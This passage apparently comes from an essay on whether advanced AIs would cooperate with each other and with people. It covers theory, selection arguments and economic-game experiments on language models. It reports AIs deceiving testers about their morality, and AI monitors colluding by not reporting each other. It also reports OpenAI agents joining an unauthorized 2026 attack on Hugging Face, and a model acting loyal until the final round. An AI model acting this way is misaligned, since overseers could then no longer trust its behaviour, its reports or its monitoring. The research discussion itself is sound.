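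Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and put the person in hospital, but it hasn't. Nobody thinks the person should reward it by infecting their friends. They add that if a virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, the host might well negotiate with it. They also allow that a host might care about viruses for their own sake.

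The papers on cooperation between programs don't claim that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. A superintelligence could show others a false copy of its code, and nobody today can prove much about what a large neural network will do.

### Merging

Two AIs that could inspect and edit minds might merge into one. Suppose one wants paperclips and the other wants staples, and a destructive war would leave each with 40% of the available metal on average. They could instead build a single successor that has both goals, check its code together and give it everything they own. If it divides the metal equally, each goal gets 50%. Neither AI could cheat afterwards, because neither would still exist as a separate party.

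The AIs needn't care about each other to do this. Agents normally have reason to protect their final goals, but here each AI accepts a successor with a different set of goals because the successor will produce more of what the AI wants now.

The AIs would have to be careful about how they combined their goals. If the successor counted each paperclip as 0.6 and each staple as 0.4, and both took the same amount of metal, it would make only paperclips. The AI that wanted staples would not agree to this. If the successor instead valued each product logarithmically, so that each additional paperclip or staple counted for less than the one before, the same weights would lead it to divide the metal 60 to 40.

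In the 1998 debate on the Singularity between Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan, one of the Extropians, suggested that directly linked minds might be more reliable and honest because they would have less individual self-interest. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggested that advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, unlike humans, whose alliances shift. They would do this by letting others scan their minds and control their motivation. In a war between many factions, a weak member of the winning alliance might then be safe forever, because its allies would be unable to turn on it.

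### Whether people could take part

Barasz and colleagues write that their results have no direct implications for humans, because people's ability to read each other is only slightly like reading code. Duclaux and colleagues help explain why this difference matters. If both players can change what they do without changing what the other side sees, cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma collapses again.

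In this game, hiding one player's intentions is enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose an AI can't see whether a person intends to keep a promise to help. The person gains 1 by breaking it, and the AI can't respond to a change of intention it doesn't see. A selfish person will therefore break the promise, and an AI that expects this won't help either.

A superintelligence might predict people so well that it could effectively read their minds, but they still couldn't read its mind. They could test it, but as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a test deters bad behaviour only if the system can't tell the test from a real situation. And people who can't tell what an AI will do can't make their own help depend on it. They can only help regardless, in which case PrudentBot would exploit them, or refuse regardless, in which case it would refuse to help them too.

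People could deal with AIs through programs that act for them. Tennenholtz had in mind software like the programs that place bids for eBay users. Such a program could hold something an AI wanted and release it only after verifying the AI's code. Its users would have to be unable to override it, since otherwise the AI would still be relying on their hidden intentions. They would also have to trust its assessment of a mind they didn't understand. The arrangement is simpler when people only have to decide whether to trust an AI, because then only the AI has to be readable.

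People could also ask for their wishes to be given some weight in a merger between AIs. A weight of one in a million would be plenty if the successor had the Sun's whole output and divided it according to the weights, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of that output. But the AIs would have a reason to give human wishes even this much weight only if people had something to offer or could threaten to resist, or if one of the AIs already cared about them.

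### Selecting AIs that behave well

People might also get cooperative AIs by selecting them. The economist Robin Hanson suggested this to the Extropians on 9 December 1998, replying to Billy Brown's claim that no fixed set of moral rules would last in a huge program that kept rewriting itself. Hanson said people could create many different AIs, watch how they treated each other in contained environments, repeatedly select the ones that behaved morally, and release them once their behaviour seemed stable. But he expected evolutionary pressures to act again after the release. He thought the only real reason for confidence would then be that moral behaviour was likely to be rewarded in a world where most others also behaved morally.

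Brown answered that even an AI only slightly smarter than humans would work out what was going on and deceive people about its morality.

This is a serious problem because selection acts on what the selectors can see. Suppose that among 1,000 AIs, 100 are kind, ten are selfish but pretend to be kind, and 890 are openly selfish. A test that removes every openly selfish AI raises the share of kind ones from 10% to 91%, but it also raises the share of pretenders from 1% to 9%. Repeating the test won't separate the two. If the kind AIs sometimes fail by mistake while the pretenders concentrate on passing, further rounds will favour the pretenders.

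However, an AI can't pretend until it understands that people are testing it. Selection might therefore work if people did most of it while the AIs were still fairly simple. An AI that came to care about others at that stage would have a reason to keep caring as it became more intelligent.

In *Moral behavior of SIs*, Mortensen (1999) proposed letting AIs evolve tit-for-tat strategies in a simulation, so that each superintelligence would be born with an instinct to be nice to others. It wouldn't have to understand the instinct, just as civilization can work without people knowing why murder is bad. He also hoped that superintelligences would develop empathy for other species, citing humans' growing concern for animals.

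An instinct's advantage over a calculation is that it can outlast the conditions that made it useful. But a tit-for-tat instinct would protect the weak poorly, because an AI that followed it would soon stop helping people who had nothing to give in return. Mortensen assumed that superintelligences would not be overwhelmingly more powerful than humans or overwhelmingly different from them, and admitted that he was probably being too anthropomorphic.

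### Natural selection among AIs

Selection may also happen without anyone planning it. Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour selfish AIs. He imagines one company telling its AI not to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and will sometimes do better, so others will copy it. As AIs take over designing new AIs, many generations could pass in minutes, with little human control.

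He then considers the mechanisms that made humans cooperative, and argues that most would work among AIs but leave people out.

Reciprocity requires each side to have something to offer. Hendrycks thinks an AI about as capable as a human might return favours, but a far more capable one would gain little from doing so. Humans likewise rarely cooperate with ravens, though they often cooperate with each other. AIs could still benefit each other, so they might exchange favours among themselves.

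Under Hamilton's rule, kin selection favours helping when the ratio of cost to benefit is smaller than relatedness. Hendrycks mistakenly writes that the ratio must be greater, but his conclusion still holds. If relatedness is 0, no benefit is large enough to satisfy the rule. Relatedness between exact copies of an AI is 1, so selection would favour helping whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost. Hendrycks notes that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not like AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

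Kin selection wouldn't necessarily lead all AIs to treat each other as family. Two models from different companies might have little in common, so it could produce rival groups of copies, like Tennenholtz's programs that help only their duplicates.

Hendrycks doesn't expect group selection to protect people either, because a group of AIs and humans would lose to a group of AIs alone unless the humans contributed something. Group selection can also make outsiders worse off. Chimpanzees are often kind to members of their own troop but attack other troops without mercy.

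Hendrycks also doubts that moral reasoning would protect people, even if AIs discovered moral truths and acted on them. An AI that wanted to maximize total pleasure might replace humans with machines that feel more pleasure using less energy. An AI that respected every rational being might refuse to kill people or lie to them, but do nothing to make their lives go well. He has more hope for deliberate measures, such as good incentives during training, an artificial conscience, and groups of cooperative AIs that restrain selfish ones.

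### Breeding under human control

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) summarizes a reply that Boudry wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems vary, that new versions inherit features from old ones, and that some versions succeed while others disappear, which is enough for natural selection in a broad sense. But they argue that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. Dogs meet the same conditions, and most dogs are friendly because people decide which ones breed and rarely choose those that bite.

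By this standard AIs are still domesticated, since people decide which models to develop and release. Companies want models that are helpful and don't embarrass them. Boudry adds that ruthless competition between companies needn't produce ruthless products. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights. Rival governments want powerful AIs too, but no government wants one that will turn against it.

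This is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish machines, but it assumes that breeders can see what they are selecting. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on every internal difference. Brown's objection to Hanson was essentially the same. Customers can't see an AI's motives the way passengers can see that a plane has crashed, and an AI that behaves well because it cares about people looks just like one that behaves well because people are watching.

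Breeders also select for their own purposes. Some people breed dogs to be aggressive, though not towards their owners, and a company might want an AI that was loyal to it and ruthless towards everyone else. Human control over which AIs reproduce could also weaken as AIs do more of the design work on their successors. Boudry accepts that superintelligent AIs could become very dangerous if people let them compete in a truly Darwinian environment, so he and Hendrycks disagree mainly about whether people will let this happen.

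Vallstrom (2026) is more optimistic even about selection without human control. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, he argues that evolution often favours cooperation, and that superintelligent AIs would be under much the same pressure as living things. Suppose two hunters have good luck on different days. Both survive if the lucky one shares each time. If neither shares, the unlucky one starves, and the other has nobody to help him when his own hunt fails.

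Sharing is easy in this example because a hunter who already has plenty gains little from more meat. Vallstrom thinks this effect gets stronger as wealth grows. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, an agent that goes from one unit to two gains 0.69 in value, but an agent with a million units gains about a millionth from one more. He suggests that advanced civilizations may therefore have no reason to colonize whole galaxies, which would explain why nobody has seen any. In dictator games, where one person divides a sum and the other can't refuse, people give away a smaller share when the sum is larger. Vallstrom counts this as evidence that people are more generous when the stakes are small compared with their wealth.

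The argument works for agents whose goals, like human well-being, have diminishing returns. An AI that values its billionth paperclip as much as its first doesn't have them. Neither does a kind of AI that can turn every extra unit of energy into another copy of itself, and selection would favour that kind for as long as there was energy left to take. The hunters share with someone who will later have meat to give, so the example supports cooperation among AIs better than kindness to people.

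### Selection against traits people value

Bostrom's 2004 essay describes how selection could produce excellent cooperation while removing almost everything humans value about it. Uploaded minds could copy themselves, and an upload that doubled every day would have more than a billion copies after 30 days. Economic growth couldn't keep up, so incomes would fall until most minds could barely afford to run. Any trait that didn't help a mind earn a living would then be a disadvantage.

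In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads hire specialized modules for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for making decisions. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, so competitors gradually displace them. The result could be an enormously productive society of cooperating parts in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work, and friendship, love and play die out. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, and he thinks we have no strong reason to be confident either way.

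Den Otter expected altruism to disappear because each superintelligence would examine it and reject it. In Bostrom's scenarios, altruism can decline without any mind rejecting it. If minds without friendship start as one in a million and spread 1% faster per generation than the rest, they will be in the majority after about 1,400 generations, or less than four years if a generation takes a day. The other minds could keep their friendships and still eventually become a tiny minority, so an agent's reasons for preserving its own goals don't keep those goals common in a population.

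Bostrom argues that the only reliable remedy would be a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could tax the most ruthlessly efficient minds and subsidize those with lives worth living, whereas a smaller power that tried this would fall behind its rivals. A superintelligence with no rivals would also be free from this competitive pressure, so the self-sufficient mind that den Otter described could most easily remain altruistic, if it started that way.

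### Cooperation at people's expense

Duclaux and colleagues simulated selection among programs that could read each other. They started with random mixtures of eight programs and let the ones with higher payoffs become more common. Every one of these populations became fully cooperative, although universal refusal to cooperate was also an equilibrium. Cooperation generally fell when they restricted what the programs could learn about each other. Eight programs are a tiny sample of possible minds, but the results were similar with other collections, including one of ten programs in which 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

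They regard this as a warning, because AI developers often rely on one AI to check another. Each AI might gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both would do better if neither reported. Keeping quiet is then cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and the people who set up the check lose. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some of the OpenAI agents involved in the 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face ended their own runs to get information for the others.

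People would therefore benefit most from AIs whose minds humans can read but other AIs can't. This will be hard to achieve, since a more intelligent AI would probably read another AI's mind better than a human could. Restricting what AIs can see of each other would also do less to stop copies of the same model from cooperating, because each copy could learn a good deal about the others by examining itself.

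## What language models have inherited from human behaviour

In 1999 den Otter and his opponents imagined two kinds of superintelligence: uploaded humans, and machines that programmers would design from scratch. Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, fit neither description. They did not evolve and are not copies of brains, but they learned most of what they can do from text that people wrote.

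This complicates den Otter's third premise, that a superintelligence would either lack the motives evolution gave humans or be able to edit them. A machine may pick up the behaviour those motives produce without having evolved.

### Learning from human text

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model predicts each word in an enormous amount of text from the words before it. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model, to make the right word a little more likely.

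Pretraining teaches a model how people behave, both kindly and unkindly, although nothing in the process rewards kindness. For example, to predict the next sentence well when a woman in a novel finds a stranger's wallet, the model must infer from the earlier chapters whether she would return it. A model that does this well has learned how both generous people and swindlers talk and act. Pretraining therefore passes on gratitude, sympathy, suspicion and hypocrisy alike, since people write about all of them.

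Language models also inherit people's theories about cooperation, which other animals don't have. Economics textbooks teach that a rational player defects in the prisoner's dilemma. A model playing this game can imitate what people do or what the textbooks recommend, and the two are quite different.

In the second stage, people score the model's answers, or another AI scores them using written principles, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that score well. More recently, developers have also trained "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before answering. This training largely uses mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result. The second stage makes some of the model's existing behaviours more common and others rarer.

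Language models can produce both selfish and generous behaviour. Phelps and Russell (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 could play different characters in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game about dividing money. *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* summarizes their work and reports that the model could act out altruism and selfishness to some extent when given descriptions of these attitudes, though it had limitations. Models can also imitate whole populations. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced the overall pattern of human choices without being told to play particular people.

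A model that behaves altruistically may not have the good of others as a final goal. It may be imitating a character, repeating what earned high scores in training, or cooperating because this serves some other goal. The difference matters because only an agent that has the good of others as a final goal has a reason to protect that goal. A model that is imitating a kind person may imitate a different character when given new instructions.

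Researchers can't observe final goals directly, but they can look for situations in which these explanations predict different behaviour. Economic games are an easy way to create such situations.

### A model that held grudges

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 144 kinds of two-player game, each for ten rounds. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0.

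GPT-4 cooperated in the first round of a ten-round game with a simple program that defected in that round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 then defected in every remaining round. It scored nothing in the first round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. Tit-for-tat would have defected once in response, then returned to cooperating and finished with 74. GPT-4 therefore gained by never cooperating again, but its partner finished with only 10.

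Akata and colleagues call this play selfish and unforgiving. It is less clear that GPT-4 was calculating its own advantage. A selfish planner would have taken into account which round was the last and how likely further rounds were, but GPT-4 didn't change its behaviour in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance of further rounds. It may have been following a rule like "never trust a cheat", which it could have learned from many human stories.

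GPT-4 also readily started cooperating again when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. Earlier experiments had found that people forgive more often when they know this.

In another experiment, 195 people played against GPT-4. Some played the ordinary version, and others played one that had to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. The second version achieved mutual cooperation slightly more often, and people were more likely to mistake it for a human. Extra reasoning therefore doesn't have to make a model less cooperative, at least when the reasoning is about its partner.

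Other early models were more generous than GPT-4 was here. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three models cooperated more than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though their strategies differed.

### Whether reasoning lowers cooperation

Den Otter expected a superintelligence to abandon altruism through reasoning. The closest available test compares models that reason before they act with models that answer immediately.

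*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) begins with a public goods game. Four players each have 100 points, which they either keep or contribute to a shared project. The project doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among the four. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so each player does better by keeping them. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

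When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to split the decision into five or six steps, contributions fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in a third of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered contributions by 58%.

Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, again with 100 trials each. One game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who receives double. Another was the dictator game, in which a player with 100 points decides how many to give to a player who has none.

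| | Dictator game: share given away | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods game: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
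| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version gave less in every game. The drop ranged from at least 93 percentage points for Gemini to a few for Claude.

They also put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Groups of only o1 averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o. The donation game showed the same pattern. However, o1 did contribute some, and it contributed more when GPT-4o was in the group.

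The title of the paper comes from a 2012 study by Rand and colleagues, who found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. They concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they reflect, though psychologists still dispute this. If the conclusion is right, language models could have inherited the pattern from people.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game that economists had already tried on people. Seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds. In each round a player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies contributions by 1.6 and shares them out. Players also choose between two groups, one of which lets them spend further tokens to reward or punish each other. The instructions don't give the models any goal.

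People contributed 18.3 tokens on average in the original experiment. The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7, and none ever gave 5 or fewer. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. One response from o1-mini included the explanation that giving nothing would maximize the model's own payoff.

People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, but the ordinary models all rewarded more often than they punished. A reward in this game moves one token from the giver to the receiver, so models that reward each other are just swapping tokens. The models seem to have inherited people's generosity without much of the anger that helps to enforce it, perhaps because developers train them to be pleasant.

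### Other explanations

The reasoning models still gave away between 28% and 42% of their points in the dictator game, where a selfish player has no reason to give anything. These results therefore don't yet show that reasoning removes concern for others.

Stranger still, o1 was less generous when each point it gave up would have helped its partner more. In the dictator game, it gave its partner 42 points on average, although the partner gained only what o1 lost. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the partner would have gained twice what o1 lost, it usually gave nothing. Fairness explains part of this difference, since the partner starts with nothing in the first game and with 100 points in the second. But o1 may also have reproduced the textbook answer to a famous puzzle. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, gave away nearly half its points in the dictator game and cooperated in only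 3% of prisoner's dilemmas, so a model can reach that answer without a long chain of thought.

Training is another possible cause. Reasoning models think for longer than ordinary ones, but their developers have also trained them on many problems with one correct answer, which may teach them to treat any question with numbers in it as a problem to solve. Li and Shirado suggest instead that reasoning techniques carry a competitive bias because researchers first developed them to beat people at games such as poker. Training on mathematics seems a more likely influence, since the link to poker is rather distant.

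The experiment on GPT-4o avoids this problem because it used the same model with and without reasoning steps. But the steps could have pushed the model towards selfishness. In one chain, GPT-4o ended by checking that its choice served its own interest, although the rules had not told it to. Asking a model to reconsider may also suggest to it that its first answer was wrong. GPT-4o's first answer was to contribute 96% of the time, so almost any change of mind would lower the rate. However, random changes of mind couldn't have pushed the rate below 50%, so the fall to 33% with 15 steps must have another cause.

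In the best single-model comparison in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at three levels of effort, and it contributed 9.3 tokens at the lowest, 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. They could afford only one run at the highest level, in which about two-thirds of decisions were very generous and nearly a third very selfish, so it would be unwise to conclude that reasoning makes o3-mini kinder. But the paper's title is too strong, because the direction of the effect depends on which models are compared.

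Ordinary models may also cooperate partly because they are bad at arithmetic. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote an explanation from Llama 3.3 70B, the most generous model in their study, that it contributed all its tokens to raise the project's earnings and therefore its own. If all seven players are in the same group, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets back less than 5 of them. Llama would recover the rest only if the other players responded with rewards or larger contributions. A model that cooperates because it has misunderstood its own interest will stop when its arithmetic improves, and its behaviour would then look the same as if reasoning had destroyed its altruism.

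These experiments could test only part of den Otter's claim, even if their results were clear. He predicted that a superintelligence would examine its motives and delete some of them. The models decided what to do with a few points, and their weights stayed the same throughout.

### Newer models

Studies from 2026 suggest that reasoning matters less than the earlier papers implied. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When the players met only once, every recent model, reasoning or non-reasoning, nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, by then an old model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

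The researchers speculate that developers now train even ordinary models on text written by reasoning models. But the researchers also told every model to maximize its own points. A model that follows this instruction has to defect, so its defection is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody had given it a goal.

The study mainly tested whether selfish players would cooperate under several kinds of rules meant to make cooperation worthwhile. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. They could see how a new partner had treated others. They could hand their decision to a mediator who would cooperate only if the other players did the same, or they could sign contracts that paid compensation for cooperating. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. The last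 column shows the result after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which the more successful models became more common.

| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single meeting | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated meetings | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These figures fit the theory of direct reciprocity very well. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 2. Cooperation between selfish players therefore requires at least an even chance of meeting again, and the players had an 80% chance. Without such rules, selection drove out the more cooperative language models, as Nowak's model predicts. Reputation was much less effective than repetition at sustaining cooperation, and slightly less effective when players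 saw more of each other's history.

The models usually justified cooperating by pointing to their own payoff. They were cooperating as den Otter thought weak creatures do, because it paid.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew the length in advance. The models were about equally good at auctions and at coordinating with a partner, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, so some models cooperated far less than people do and others far more.

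Which company made a model was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than its size or ability to reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate with extended thinking (39.3%) as without it (39.8%). Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell only from 28.5% to 26.5% when it reasoned. Li and Shirado had found much larger differences a year earlier for o1 and the older Gemini.

Models did not become steadily more selfish as they improved. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Anthropic's most capable models cooperated far more than its cheaper ones.

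Affonso argues that models learn strategic skill from the text they all share, and that each company's later training shapes how cooperative they are. The study didn't vary the training, so it can't prove this, but the explanation fits the results. It is also consistent with Bostrom's claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, at least in the weak sense that similarly skilled models can behave very differently towards a partner. Developers can therefore strengthen the cooperative part of a model's human inheritance or nearly eliminate it, possibly without meaning to.

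### What happens in the last round

Selfish players have no reason to help in a round they know is the last, so that round can help distinguish cooperation as a means from cooperation for its own sake.

Affonso found three patterns. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of the rounds up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated at the start and still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

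Gemini's play looks like a clear case of cooperation as an instrumental goal. Its written reasoning often mentioned trust and reputation through the ninth round, then switched to strategy and defection in the tenth. Anyone who saw only the first nine rounds would have thought it a reasonably loyal partner.

Claude is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that it values cooperation for its own sake, and notes that it still wrote about fairness and mutual benefit at the end of the game. But he allows that Claude may not have applied the reasoning about last rounds to its own choice.

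Opus 4.6's response to defection also counts against the idea that it wanted its partners to do well. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. In the standard version of this game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Helping a cooperator therefore takes 2 points from the helper and gives the partner 3, while helping a defector takes only 1 and gives the partner 4. An agent that valued its partner's points half as much as its own would help the defector and not the cooperator.

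Opus did the reverse, which is close to tit-for-tat. If it copies its partner's last move in every round, it will still cooperate in the tenth and last round with every partner who has treated it well. It may follow this rule without any further aim, as gulls follow theirs, or it may aim to be fair. Either way, like the tit-for-tat instinct Mortensen proposed, the rule would do little for people with nothing to offer in return.

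### Cooperation with similar partners

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested whether models cooperate more with partners that resemble them. In an ordinary one-round prisoner's dilemma, the newer models defected essentially every time. But when the researchers gave them a score for how similar the other player was, six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

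This makes sense for a selfish player. If my partner thinks exactly as I do, we will both cooperate or both defect, and I would rather we both cooperated. Programs that help only their exact copies rely on a similar idea. In this study, more reasoning made the models follow the theory more closely, so reasoning can support or undermine cooperation, depending on what the player knows about its partner.

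This result is not encouraging for people, however, because a language model is much less similar to them than to another copy of itself. AIs have also cooperated with each other on a large scale against people's wishes. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that several hundred OpenAI agents being tested had joined the unauthorized attack on Hugging Face in July.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

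A model's behaviour in one of these games is often a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than people did in the game with rewards and punishments. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds the models could see, and Llama cooperated in every prisoner's dilemma when it answered without reasoning. In Affonso's test, it cooperated 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22% of the time after its partner had defected. The three studies used different instructions, payoffs and partners, and these differences seem to have affected Llama's choices more than any stable attitude did.

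*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, likewise concludes that extra information in the instructions can easily influence how models play. It describes an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-3.5 was very sensitive to whether the game was about, say, diplomacy or a casual friendship. Models that act for customers will usually have instructions about whose interests to serve, and a model can be very cooperative with its user while treating everyone else badly. Affonso cites a study in which AI agents carried out requests to behave dishonestly 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for people.

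The points in these games are also worth nothing to a model. When people play for money, being generous leaves them with less to spend. A model that gives away half its points may only be showing that it can predict what a decent person would do. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not checked whether models' play in games predicts their performance in realistic joint work, and reports that it does for teams of models doing scientific tasks. This is useful evidence, but the members of a scientific team share a goal, and den Otter was worried about a mind whose goals conflict with everyone else's.

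Models may behave better when they detect a test, and in some of these experiments the researchers told them about it. Li and Shirado, for example, began every trial by telling the model that it was taking part in a study.

None of these models is a superintelligence, and few of the games give one player much more power than the other. The dictator game is the most unequal, because the player with the points decides how many to give away and the partner can't respond. All eight models that Li and Shirado tested gave away more than a quarter of their points in this game. A superintelligence would decide about real resources, and developers might have trained it for much longer on achieving results than on human writing, so the habits it inherited could be weaker.
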